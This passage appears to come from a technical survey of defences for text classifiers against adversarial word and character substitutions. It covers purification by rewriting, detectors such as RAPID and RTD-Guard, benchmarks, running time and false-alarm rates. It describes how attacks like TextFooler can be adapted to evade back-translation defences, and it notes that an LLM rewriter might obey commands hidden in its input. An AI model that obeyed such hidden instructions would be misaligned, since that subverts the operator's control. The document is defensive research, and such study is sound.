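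The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the attacks pushed classifiers to different levels of confidence. With two labels, Yin and colleagues' requirement of 90% confidence corresponds to a target probability of 0.10 for the correct label. About two-thirds of the decline in acceptable English that Shen and colleagues measured occurs below that probability. Yoo and colleagues likewise found that texts pushed to 99% confidence had more grammatical errors and drifted further from the original meaning. The studies also used different attacks and measures, and a sentence can become ungrammatical without changing its meaning.

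Individual texts can be badly altered even when the average change is small. One of Yin and colleagues' far-boundary examples changes a company's plan to invest "over the next five years" to "over the next five decades". The article's topic label should stay the same, but a reader would be misinformed about the plan's timescale.

Shen and colleagues' evidence that meaning suffers is weaker than their figures for altered words. They present reviews in which TextFooler changed "great" to "whopping" and PWWS changed "work perfectly" to "work dead", and write that most of the examples they analysed had changed in meaning, but they did not ask people to rate the examples. The classifier was also only 81% to 87% confident in its wrong labels for the four reviews they print. TextDefense still worked well at about that level of confidence, so these reviews illustrate the poor quality of the attacks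 in general more than the loss of meaning that comes with high confidence.

An attacker can therefore raise the model's confidence enough to evade some detectors before the text degrades too far. At 90% confidence, softmax and RDE miss most of TextFooler's examples on SST-2, while people see little difference in meaning. ADDMU performs much better at that level, but Yin and colleagues did not test it at 98%, the level at which TextDefense's AUC fell to 0.645.

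## Rewriting the input before it is classified

Detectors that depend on the classifier's confidence can miss an attack that produces a wrong label with high confidence. Purification instead uses a second model, R, to rewrite the text before the classifier, F, labels it, so the system returns F(R(x)) rather than F(x). The rewrite should keep the meaning but remove the exact words or misspellings that flipped the label. TextShield used translation to do this for disguised Chinese characters.

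An operator can rewrite every text or only those that a detector flags. Rewriting every text needs no detector, but it runs a second model on all the clean texts and may damage them. Rewriting only flagged texts avoids most of this computation and damage, but an attack that the detector misses reaches the classifier unchanged.

### Masking and refilling every text

In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) used the same BERT network to rewrite the text and to classify it. Their system makes ten copies of a text, masks random words in each, inserts extra masks between words and uses BERT to fill the gaps. It then averages the classifier's probabilities over the ten results.

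On IMDB, the defended model's accuracy was 93.0% on clean reviews. When TextFooler could choose from 12 substitutes per word, the model's accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary BERT. With 50 substitutes per word, it fell to 51.0%. Accuracy under attack was lower on AG News, at 61.5% with 12 substitutes and 34.9% with 50.

The rewrites were often poor English. One rewrite of an attacked review contains "oils can not last endless", and another turns "powerboards" into "power skateboards". The classifier still labelled the review correctly with about 80% confidence. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the text and averaging the results, as in RS&V, rather than from recovering what the reviewer wrote. In a smaller test where the classifier had no special training, accuracy under TextFooler was 72% with several rewrites and 20% with one.

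The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats this method as a forerunner of DiffuseDef, which alters the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself. DiffuseDef adds random noise to the representation, removes the noise in several steps and averages the results.

### A rewriter trained on attacks

ATINTER, which Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, learns to reverse an attack. Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on a classifier's training texts and kept every intermediate version, not only the final one. If an attack changes x to x₁, then x₂, and so on up to xₖ, they trained the language model T5 so that

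R(xᵢ) = x for every step i, and R(x) = x

The second condition trains the rewriter to leave clean text unchanged, and the rewriter mostly did so. When ATINTER rewrote BERT's input, accuracy on clean text fell by at most half a percentage point on each of four datasets.

Protection varied much more. On AG News, the share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose from 18.2% to 73.0%, but on SST-2 it rose only from 4.8% to 24.0%. ATINTER also gave some protection against DeepWordBug's typos, which were not in its training data, but almost none against BAE on SST-2, where the share of failed attacks went from 33.9% to 34.2%. BAE's replacements fit their context, so the rewriter is less likely to change them.

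A rewriter trained on SST-2 film reviews raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks on AG News to 30.8%, less than half the share achieved by training on AG News. Larger rewriters stopped more attacks. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, 21.9% of attempts failed with a 60-million-parameter T5 and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter T5, compared with about 20% for undefended BERT. The standard version, with 220 million parameters, took 95 milliseconds per text, while a defence that retrains the classifier took 22 milliseconds.

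### Three rewrites and a vote

The gains from larger rewriters suggest using a much larger model. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, without training it on attacks. They prompted it to restate each text in three ways:

- a paraphrase in a neutral tone, without distinctive style or complicated syntax;
- a summary that keeps the main points;
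- a back-translation, which means translating the text into another language and back into English.

The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label wins. If all three labels differ, the method uses the summary's label, because summaries did best on attacked text. With two possible labels, if each version independently had an 80% chance of being labelled correctly, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The gain is probably smaller, because one model writes all three versions and may repeat the same mistake. For the back-translation, GPT-4o returns only the final English, so the output doesn't confirm that the text went through another language.

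For operators who cannot send texts to an outside service, Jiang and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2, one for each kind of rewrite. They collected 10,000 sentences from the internet, had GPT-4o rewrite them, and trained each copy to predict GPT-4o's rewrite y from the original sentence x, token by token:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens of y, x)

The table shows accuracy for BERT on SST-2 and RoBERTa on AG News.

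| Dataset | Attack | No defence | ATINTER | GPT-4o vote | GPT-2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 91.7% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 15.5% | 26.4% | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 12.3% | 24.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| SST-2 | TextBugger | 27.4% | 41.9% | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 4.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| AG News | None | 94.6% | 93.9% | 92.4% | 88.8% |
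| AG News | DeepWordBug | 32.9% | 43.7% | 87.4% | 78.3% |
| AG News | PWWS | 41.5% | 63.5% | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| AG News | TextBugger | 43.0% | 65.0% | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 17.3% | 74.4% | 86.3% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o's rewrites handle typos and synonyms about equally well, which few of the older defences do. Jiang and colleagues write that rewriting can also improve accuracy on clean text. The rise in the table from 91.7% to 92.1% on clean SST-2 is weak evidence for this, because it is probably one extra correct answer. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 277, so each test set probably held 277 texts. Better evidence comes from four SST-2 classifiers that the researchers trained on poisoned data. The GPT-4o vote raised their clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. On AG News, the vote lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points for the ordinary classifier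 and by 4.3 to 5.4 points for the poisoned ones.

The method does not train on adversarial examples or assume a particular type of alteration. It does not quite meet the third condition for an attack-agnostic defence, because the researchers chose among five candidate prompts for each kind of rewrite partly by how well the prompts countered attacks.

Each text needs three rewrites and three runs of the classifier. Jiang and colleagues present the GPT-2 version as much cheaper. It probably is, but they measured neither running time nor price.

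### Repairing only flagged texts

Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, start with a detector. Their system, RAPID, trains one network to classify texts and to recognise adversarial ones, using examples from BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. It therefore needs adversarial training data. An incoming text then goes through three steps:

1. The detector labels the text clean or adversarial. If it is clean, the classifier's label stands.
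2. If it is adversarial, RAPID assumes that the predicted label is wrong and runs the PWWS attack on the text to change that label.
3. RAPID makes three altered versions this way, compares their internal representations, and returns the label of the version most similar to the others.

Attacking the text again can restore the correct label because the nearest label across the decision boundary is usually the original one.

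RAPID repaired 99% or more of the SST-2 and Amazon examples it detected in nearly every test. Repair is easier on those datasets because they have only two labels, so once RAPID has decided that the predicted label is wrong, any attack that changes the label must produce the right one. The results on AG News, with four labels, and Yahoo! Answers, with ten, are better evidence of how well RAPID repairs examples. It repaired between 92% and 97% of those it detected in these two datasets.

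Yang and Li report a false positive rate of about 2% for RAPID, far below the 12% of clean Amazon reviews that TextDefense flagged. But a false alarm from RAPID can do more harm, because TextDefense only marks a text as suspicious, while RAPID uses PWWS to try to change its label. PWWS succeeds on most clean texts too, so a false alarm can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

The detector caught 87% to 97% of PWWS and TextFooler examples, and 58% to 82% of BAE's. Yang and Li also tried four attacks that it had not trained on. PSO and IGA search for combinations of word substitutions, and CLARE uses a language model to make changes that suit the context. These are the detection rates:

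| Attack | AG News | Yahoo! Answers | SST-2 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 68% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| IGA | 77% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| DeepWordBug | 73% | 73% | 95% | 87% |
| CLARE | 63% | 65% | 63% | 60% |

RAPID transfers well to unseen attacks on reviews, except CLARE. The detector missed more than a third of CLARE's examples on every dataset. Yang and Li also had ChatGPT write 100 adversarial texts per dataset. RAPID's accuracy on them was between 61% and 82%, compared with 37% to 59% for RS&V.

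The detection rates are more reliable than some of the final accuracies. On AG News, PSO cut accuracy to 14.8%, and RAPID detected 68% of the adversarial examples. Repairing all of those would raise accuracy to at most about 73%, but Yang and Li report 90.4%. They do not explain how the system would correct examples it failed to detect.

Clean texts pass through RAPID in less than a hundredth of a second, while each repair takes 0.6 to 4.6 seconds. This suits a service that receives few attacks, but someone could slow the service down by sending many texts that the detector flags.

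### Prompts that contain the answer

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite texts attacked with TextFooler, and report 81.3% accuracy on AG News with BERT. However, their prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label, which would not be known in real use, and asked for a sentence that would be classified that way. When the prompt asked only for a paraphrase, as it would have to in practice, accuracy was 52.7%, still well above the 19.4% of undefended BERT.

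In one of their examples, an attack changed the chief of the Wiltshire police fraud squad into a "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item. GPT-3.5's rewrite kept that phrase and changed the words around it, and the classifier again labelled the item science and technology, with 98% confidence. A rewrite can therefore restore the original label without removing the attacker's words.

Newer systems use reasoning models. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) prompts DeepSeek-Reasoner to check a text for suspicious characters, words, structure and meaning, then return a cleaned version with an explanation. Averaged over three datasets of short texts, the defence cut the success rates of two attacks on GPT-3.5 from 37% and 43% to 24% each. On SST-2, the attacks still succeeded 41% and 49% of the time. The paper reports no accuracy for clean texts and describes the system as too slow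 for real-time use.

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), Bethany, Choo and colleagues applied purification to attacks that rewrite whole sentences, which most defences here were not tested on. Their defence targets complicated sentences and hedging, and it cut the success rate of such attacks on fact-checking systems by up to 65%. They designed it after studying the successful attacks, so it is not attack-agnostic.

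### Attacks that take the rewriter into account

Jiang and colleagues say that their framework is more resilient to "adaptive attacks", by which they largely mean an attacker who switches from one type of attack to another, such as from synonyms to typos. They tested this, but only with static attacks. They attacked the unprotected classifier and rewrote the finished texts afterwards, so no attacker searched for a text that would still fool the classifier after rewriting.

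Li and colleagues set a harder test by attacking their masking system as a whole, so the attacker saw the classifier's confidence after purification and could choose words accordingly. The drop to 34.9% on AG News comes from this test. Gupta and colleagues apparently did the same with ATINTER, since they report separate query counts for each defence. TextFooler needed an average of 334 queries per AG News text without ATINTER and 520 with it. Both teams used standard attacks, which treat the rewriter and classifier as one black box. Gupta and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the rewriter itself, but they did not explore this.

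This difference distorts comparisons between defences. Moraffah and colleagues compared their 81.3% with the 34.9% that Li and colleagues had published, although their own attacker never queried the rewriter. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with ATINTER may have the same flaw. Their figures for ATINTER on SST-2 are within about two points of those Gupta and colleagues published, although rewriting finished adversarial texts should be an easier test. If ATINTER was tested against attacks that could query it and GPT-4o was not, part of GPT-4o's large lead comes from the test conditions.

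Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, did optimise texts against a specific rewriter. They translated adversarial film reviews into Spanish, German or French and back into English. On average, at least one of the three languages restored the correct label for about 66% of the examples from six attacks. They then modified three of the attacks to account for translation. The modified attacks succeeded on 60% to 75% as many texts as the originals, and every successful example survived translation through the languages the attacker had planned for. When the defender used a different language, 67% to 74% of the modified TextFooler's examples survived, compared with about 51% of the original's.

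Bhandari and Chen's figures only partly support their conclusion that the quality of the texts hardly changed. On Yelp, the average similarity between TextFooler's texts and the originals fell from 0.93 to 0.82, and they did not ask people to judge the meaning. The experiment still shows that back-translation alone gives little protection against an attacker who expects it. Jiang and colleagues' vote should be harder to defeat, because the attacker has to mislead the classifier on at least two of three rewrites, and GPT-4o's wording can vary from run to run. Neither team tested a vote over several rewrites against an attacker who planned for it.

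### Rewrites that change the meaning

A rewriter can remove the evidence that the classifier needs. Guan and colleagues give the example of a film review that praises most of the film, complains about the ending and closes with "except for that, I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner correctly treated "hate" as an attacker's substitution and changed it to "love". But if a reviewer really had closed with a sarcastic or contradictory remark, the same reasoning would lead the rewriter to reverse the verdict, in effect deciding the sentiment before the classifier runs.

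Jiang and colleagues' instruction to paraphrase in a neutral, formal tone carries a similar risk for toxicity filters, because it could soften the insults the filter is meant to find. They tested the instruction only on film reviews and news topics. Gupta and colleagues advise operators to evaluate ATINTER thoroughly before using it to detect toxicity or hate speech.

The rewriter can also distort the meaning of the attacked text. An AG News article reported that consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs "reversed". TextFooler changed "reversed" to "quashed", and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article to attribute the fall in prices to "a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier still correctly labelled the rewrite as business news, with 99.9% confidence, because the topic had not changed. A fact-checking system given the same rewrite would be checking a false claim.

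RAPID can restore the correct label without making the text more sensible. In one of Yang and Li's examples, an attack changed a review's claim that an idea "knows few continental divides" to "screw few continental split". RAPID changed "screw" to "bang", which was enough to correct the label. Yang and Li say that RAPID repairs "semantics", by which they mean the features the classifier computes, so the repaired text is not meant for a person to read.

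Using a large language model to rewrite the input adds another weakness, because a model that follows instructions might obey a command hidden in the text it is supposed to restate. Guan and colleagues prompted the model to look for embedded commands but did not measure how reliably it finds them.

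## Comparisons across attack types, running time and false alarms

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments, in which each team chose its own attacks, texts and classifiers. Researchers have to run detectors on the same texts to rank them. An operator also needs to know how long each detector takes to run and how often it will flag honest users.

### Two shared benchmarks

Yoo and colleagues published a benchmark of ready-made adversarial examples together with RDE, their density detector. The benchmark covers four word-level attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted), four datasets (IMDB, Yelp, AG News and SST-2) and four classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and two older networks). Making such examples is slow, and TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, needed up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 from IMDB reviews.

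For the main test, Yoo and colleagues draw two separate groups of texts, attack one and leave the other clean. They discard failed attacks and keep the two groups about equal in size. They set each detector's threshold so that it flags 10% of clean texts.

Text length made a large difference. With BERT, RDE caught 97% of TextFooler's examples and 94% of BAE's on IMDB, where the median review has 161 words. On SST-2, where the median is 16 words, it caught 66% and 48%. The choice of classifier can matter as much. Against TextFooler on Yelp, a plain Gaussian fitted to the classifier's features had an AUC of 0.665 with BERT and 0.963 with RoBERTa.

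Colombo and colleagues extended the benchmark to nine attacks in STAKEOUT, which covers IMDB, AG News and SST-2 with BERT and RoBERTa. They added DeepWordBug, TextBugger, the typo attack of Pruthi and colleagues, the search-based IGA and an early word-replacement attack by Kuleshov. They also repeated each test with ten samples of texts. The table gives averages for BERT and includes LAROUSSE, their own detector. The last two columns show how many clean texts each detector flags when it catches 90% of adversarial ones.

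| Attack | What it changes | LAROUSSE, AUC | LAROUSSE, clean texts flagged | Perplexity, clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFAdjusted | Words | 0.969 | 8% | 70% |
| TextFooler | Words | 0.933 | 18% | 49% |
| BAE | Words | 0.913 | 23% | 73% |
| PWWS | Words | 0.913 | 29% | 54% |
| TextBugger | Letters and words | 0.946 | 33% | 47% |
| Kuleshov | Words | 0.919 | 47% | 65% |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 0.916 | 49% | 39% |
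| IGA | Words | 0.901 | 61% | 54% |
| Pruthi | Letters | 0.858 | 69% | 74% |

LAROUSSE makes no assumptions about the attack, but its false positive rate ranges from 8% to 69%. Much of this variation does not show up in AUC. For example, AUC is almost the same for BAE and DeepWordBug, but to catch 90% of adversarial examples, LAROUSSE flags twice as many clean texts for DeepWordBug as for BAE.

Of the nine attacks, TFAdjusted makes the most careful changes to the text, but it is the easiest for LAROUSSE to detect. A likely reason is that its strict constraints leave it few options, so it succeeds mainly on texts the classifier was already unsure about. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, TFAdjusted flipped BERT's label on only 11% of IMDB reviews and 5% of AG News articles.

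In Colombo and colleagues' tests on BERT, LAROUSSE flagged an average of 50% of clean texts for the three attacks that change letters and 31% for the other six. These averages suggest that attacks on letters are harder to detect, although Colombo and colleagues conclude that attacks on words are. Yin and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, but they too found Pruthi's typos the hardest to detect. Whether an attack changes letters or words therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how hard it is to detect.

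Perplexity did better than LAROUSSE on DeepWordBug and IGA, although it was much worse overall. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of score for this reason. They also found that the false positive rate for Kuleshov's attack and Pruthi's typos on IMDB varied by more than 30 percentage points from one sample of clean texts to another. A lead of a few points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

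### The 2026 comparison

Zhu and colleagues tested seven detectors, including their own RTD-Guard, on Yoo and colleagues' examples. They used all four attacks but only BERT, and every dataset except SST-2, on which detection had been hardest. These are the results on AG News for two of the attacks:

| Detector | TextFooler, AUC | BAE, AUC | TextFooler, caught at 10% false positives | BAE, caught at 10% false positives |
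|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.886 | 0.663 | 69.5% | 23.0% |
| FGWS | 0.842 | 0.716 | 82.4% | 65.0% |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.935 | 0.912 | 78.3% | 68.3% |
| GradMask | 0.964 | 0.945 | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| RDE | 0.971 | 0.953 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| WDR | 0.972 | 0.958 | 96.5% | 91.4% |
| RTD-Guard | 0.984 | 0.978 | 97.5% | 98.1% |

RTD-Guard had the highest scores in 11 of the 12 dataset-attack combinations. The exception was TFAdjusted on IMDB, where RDE caught 98.7% and RTD-Guard 96.3%. RTD-Guard's lead in AUC is small but makes a practical difference against BAE. On AG News, it missed 1.9% of BAE's examples, while WDR missed 8.6%.

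RTD-Guard's lead over RDE is probably smaller than the table suggests. On the same benchmark, Yoo and colleagues reported that RDE caught 96.6% of BAE's examples on AG News, compared with 89.6% in Zhu and colleagues' run. Zhu and colleagues' AUCs for RDE are closer to those Yoo and colleagues gave for a version without the robust covariance estimate on all eight combinations for IMDB and AG News, so they may have run that version. With the original figures, RTD-Guard's lead on BAE shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to 1.5. Its lead on PWWS remains above nine points, because it caught 98.1% of examples there and Yoo and colleagues' RDE caught 88.7%.

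Some of the other baselines were tuned using knowledge of the attack that a real defender would lack. Zhu and colleagues masked two words with GradMask for TFAdjusted and one for the other attacks, because those settings gave the best results. In the original benchmark, Yoo and colleagues tuned FGWS's threshold for rare words separately on held-out examples of each attack.

### Letters, words and whole sentences in one test

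Neither benchmark includes an attack that rewrites whole sentences. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) tested one detector on attacks at all three levels. They trained a BERT network to separate original texts from the output of four attacks: DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SCPN, which paraphrases sentences. They then tested it on those four attacks and three new ones, using 500 adversarial and 500 clean texts each time. The table gives F1 scores. MNLI is a dataset for judging how two sentences relate.

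| Attack | Level | In training | MR | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters | Yes | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.926 |
| TextBugger | Letters | No | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.894 |
| TextFooler | Words | Yes | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.874 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | Yes | 0.835 | 0.887 | 0.872 |
| Genetic search | Words | No | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.864 |
| SCPN | Sentences | Yes | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
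| GAN | Sentences | No | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.852 |

The detector transferred well, even to GAN, which generates new sentences with a neural network. But it caught only 71% of the genetic attack's examples on the longer IMDB reviews.

Wang and colleagues call the defence they built on this detector "universal", but the test supports a narrower claim, because every new attack altered text at the same level (letter, word or sentence) as an attack in the training data. To find out whether the detector handles an unfamiliar type of alteration, they would have had to train it only on attacks that alter letters or words and then test it on attacks that alter sentences.

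They also measured how many examples a detector needs when it trains on a single attack. For DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 95.0% within the first 100 adversarial examples. For TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms that look odd only in context, accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 74.6% over the first 100 and kept improving until about 4,000.

The high scores on whole-sentence attacks may partly reflect clumsy paraphrasing. In one example, SCPN turned a review's "easygoing blend of comedy and romance" into an "easytravel mixture". SCPN was also a weak attack, since BERT still labelled 71.8% of SST-2 texts correctly under it, compared with 11.8% under BERT-Attack.

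### What the benchmarks leave out

A current language model can paraphrase a review without leaving words like "easytravel". Neither shared benchmark contains such attacks. Their newest dataset dates from 2015, so none of the honest reviews or articles came from a language model either. Detectors that look for improbable words might behave differently on honest text that a person drafted with a language model. RAPID's errors on the adversarial texts that ChatGPT wrote for Yang and Li give some indication of the difficulty.

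The victim classifiers are also small. Neither benchmark includes a large language model that labels texts in response to a prompt, so their results give little evidence of how the detectors would work with one. Some detectors would also need adapting. For example, RTD-Guard compares two confidence values, but a language model might return only a label. Zhu and colleagues leave hidden instructions and other attacks on large language models to future work.

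Mixtures of attacks get little attention. TextBugger can combine typos and synonyms in one text, but each row of the benchmarks contains the output of only one attack. A real service would receive several attacks at once and could not adjust its settings for each. This matters most for detectors like GradMask and FGWS, whose settings in these tests depended on the attack. RDE uses the same threshold for every attack, so its detection rate on a mixture would be a weighted average of its rates on the separate attacks.

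Both benchmarks use only English datasets. A language with more varied word endings would give attackers other ways to alter a word, and some detectors rely on English resources such as WordNet.

### When the true label has changed

Software generated the examples in these benchmarks, and many are invalid because people would no longer give them the original label. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the BAE attack changed a film's "bright sheen" to a "bad sheen", so a classifier that labels the new sentence negative is correct.

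Yin and colleagues suspected that such texts explained many of their detector's misses. They asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, three per review, to relabel attacked reviews as positive or negative. The workers chose the opposite of the original label for 59.7% of the BAE examples on SST-2 that ADDMU had missed, compared with 13.6% of those it had caught.

These figures allow a rough correction. ADDMU caught 45.9% of BAE's examples on SST-2.

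1. Of every 1,000 examples, ADDMU caught 459 and missed 541.
2. About 62 of those caught (13.6%) had a changed label, which leaves 397 valid ones.
3. About 323 of those missed (59.7%) had a changed label, which leaves 218 valid ones.
4. ADDMU therefore caught 397 of 615 valid examples, or 65%.

The same calculation for the other tests gives smaller corrections:

| Dataset and attack | Label changed, among caught | Label changed, among missed | Reported detection rate | Rate on valid examples |
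|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% | 67.1% | 74% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% | 45.9% | 65% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% | 78.7% | 83% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 78% |

The corrected rates are estimates that depend on the relabelled texts being representative of the whole test set. Some of the disagreement may also be unrelated to the attack. When Garg and Ramakrishnan tested BAE, their annotators disagreed with the labels of 4% to 10% of unaltered texts.

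Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, report even worse figures. Their annotators judged only 25.5% of the examples from an attack based on a language model to be valid, 20.0% of those from a synonym attack and 31.5% of those from a typo attack. One invalid example changes "I love the way that it took chances" to "I hate the way". Another, from TextBugger, begins "I lve the way that it took cances". A reader could still tell that the second is positive, so part of the gap between the two studies probably arises because Chen and colleagues also reject texts whose meaning has changed, whereas Yin and colleagues asked only about the label.

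### Unnatural text and easy detection

Invalid examples can make a detector look worse than it is, while clumsily written ones can make it look better because they are easy to recognise. In a companion paper, *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022), the same team argues that most adversarial examples are too unnatural to occur in practice, and that researchers have therefore exaggerated how fragile classifiers are.

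Wang and colleagues trained a detector and made the attacks discard any text it rated as more likely adversarial than not. On short film reviews from MR, this cut DeepWordBug's success rate from 82.2% to 8.5%, BERT-Attack's from 84.7% to 13.9% and TextFooler's from 80.5% to 35.2%. The detector can catch flaws that other checks miss. In one review, an attack changed "couldn't have done any better" to "couldn't have done any best". Wang and colleagues report that a grammar checker found no new error and that the similarity score stayed high, but their detector gave the text a 97.6% probability of being adversarial.

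This shows that the detector recognises most of the attacks' output. It is weaker evidence that people would find the output unnatural, because the detector was trained on examples from the same attacks and may have learned patterns specific to those attacks. The results for BERT-Attack suggest that it did. BERT-Attack lost more of its success than TextFooler did, although its output is usually more fluent. A score that measured only naturalness should have affected BERT-Attack less than TextFooler.

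Chen and colleagues object to any filtering of unnatural text. They note that a fluency filter might remove a review with the typos "chancs" and "takke", even though real users write this way and the meaning is clear. They propose instead measuring robustness at several levels of alteration and giving more weight to lightly altered texts, which are more likely to be valid.

Both sides can be right, because only some attackers need natural text. Clumsy text is a realistic test when someone posting abuse only needs the target to understand it. But when a fake review has to persuade customers, a detector's scores on clumsy examples exaggerate how well it would protect a service.

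### Counting queries

A detector's running time depends largely on how many times it runs the victim classifier. The table compares the number of runs for texts of 44 and 161 words, the median lengths for AG News and IMDB. Each count includes the one run that an unprotected service would need.

| Detector | Classifier runs for n words | 44 words | 161 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, RDE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
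| FGWS, UAPAD, RTD-Guard | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GradMask | 2, plus a gradient | 2 | 2 |
| TextDefense, sampling two words | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| RS&V | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| WDR, TextDefense on all words | n + 1 | 45 | 162 |
| ADDMU | At least 110 | 110 | 110 |
| MLMD | 3n + 1 | 133 | 484 |

VoteTRANS is missing from the table because it can stop early and so has no fixed count.

For a customer who pays a commercial service per query, these counts determine the cost. Delay also depends on whether the queries can run in parallel. WDR's deletions do not depend on one another, so an operator with enough hardware can run them all at once. VoteTRANS has to wait for each vote, because the result determines whether it continues.

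### Measuring time

Query counts leave out the detector's own computation, such as running a second language model. Zhu and colleagues timed each method on 2,444 AG News texts from the TextFooler test, on one graphics card. BERT alone took 8.9 seconds. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds, of which two runs of BERT account for 17.8 and ELECTRA's discriminator for the remaining 17.5. WDR took 384.1 seconds, about 43 times as long as BERT alone, which fits the 45 runs expected for an article of median length.

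BERT is a small model by current standards, so computation other than running BERT makes up much of these totals. With a larger classifier, the number of times a detector runs it would matter more. The last two columns below estimate the times for a classifier 100 times slower than BERT, assuming each detector's other computation takes the same time.

| Method | Measured time | Relative to classifier alone | Estimate, slower classifier | Relative to classifier alone |
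|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 8.9 s | 1 | 890 s | 1 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 4.0 | 1,798 s | 2.0 |
| RDE | 63.9 s | 7.2 | 945 s | 1.1 |
| FGWS | 78.3 s | 8.8 | 1,841 s | 2.1 |
| GradMask | 168.3 s | 18.9 | Up to 16,830 s | Up to 18.9 |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 43.2 | 38,410 s | 43.2 |

With RDE, for example, one run of BERT takes 8.9 of the 63.9 seconds and the density calculation takes the other 55. With the slower classifier, the total is 890 + 55 = 945 seconds. RTD-Guard is the fastest detector in the table with BERT, but RDE would be faster if one run of the classifier took more than about 37 seconds for the whole batch, or four times as long as BERT. However, RDE needs the classifier's internal features, so RTD-Guard would still be the faster choice for someone who can only submit texts and read the results.

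A smaller discriminator saves little time. Using the smallest version of ELECTRA cut RTD-Guard's total running time from 35.3 to 28.8 seconds, and with a large classifier the difference would be negligible.

GradMask's running time probably reflects its implementation more than the method. It needs two runs and one gradient calculation, which should take about four or five times as long as a single run, but it took 19 times as long. Perplexity took 123.1 seconds because it runs GPT-2 on every text. It does not use the victim classifier to compute its score, so this time would be the same for a classifier of any size.

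### False alarms when attacks are rare

About half the texts in the main benchmark tests are adversarial. On most services the share is likely to be far smaller, and this changes what a flag means. Let π be the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct, or precision, is

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

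RTD-Guard catches about 98% of adversarial texts at a false positive rate of 10%. If a service receives 100,000 messages and one in every 1,000 is an attack, then at these rates RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless messages.

1. There are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 98 of them.
2. There are 99,900 clean messages, and it flags 10% of them, or 9,990.
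3. Of the 10,088 flags, 98 are correct, which is about 1%.

If a moderator needed 30 seconds to check each flag, finding those 98 attacks would take 84 hours. If the service rejected flagged messages automatically, it would block one legitimate message in ten.

The next table shows how precision depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. It assumes a true positive rate of 98% throughout, which is optimistic for the lower false positive rates because a stricter threshold catches fewer attacks.

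| Share of attacks | 10% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

With one attack per 1,000 messages, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the flagged messages to be attacks. That is a hundredth of the 10% used in the benchmarks, and results at 10% do not show how many attacks a detector would catch at 0.1%. Yoo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they expected researchers to tighten the 10% standard as detectors improved, but Zhu and colleagues still used it in 2026.

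Yoo and colleagues' data show the effect on a smaller scale. In a second version of their test, they used the same texts in both clean and attacked form, so attacks that rarely succeed contributed few adversarial examples. For TFAdjusted on IMDB, the test had roughly one adversarial text for every nine clean ones. RDE still caught 98.8% of the adversarial texts, and its AUC barely changed, but its F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.737. At one attack per 1,000 messages, the detector in the example above would have an F1 of about 0.02.

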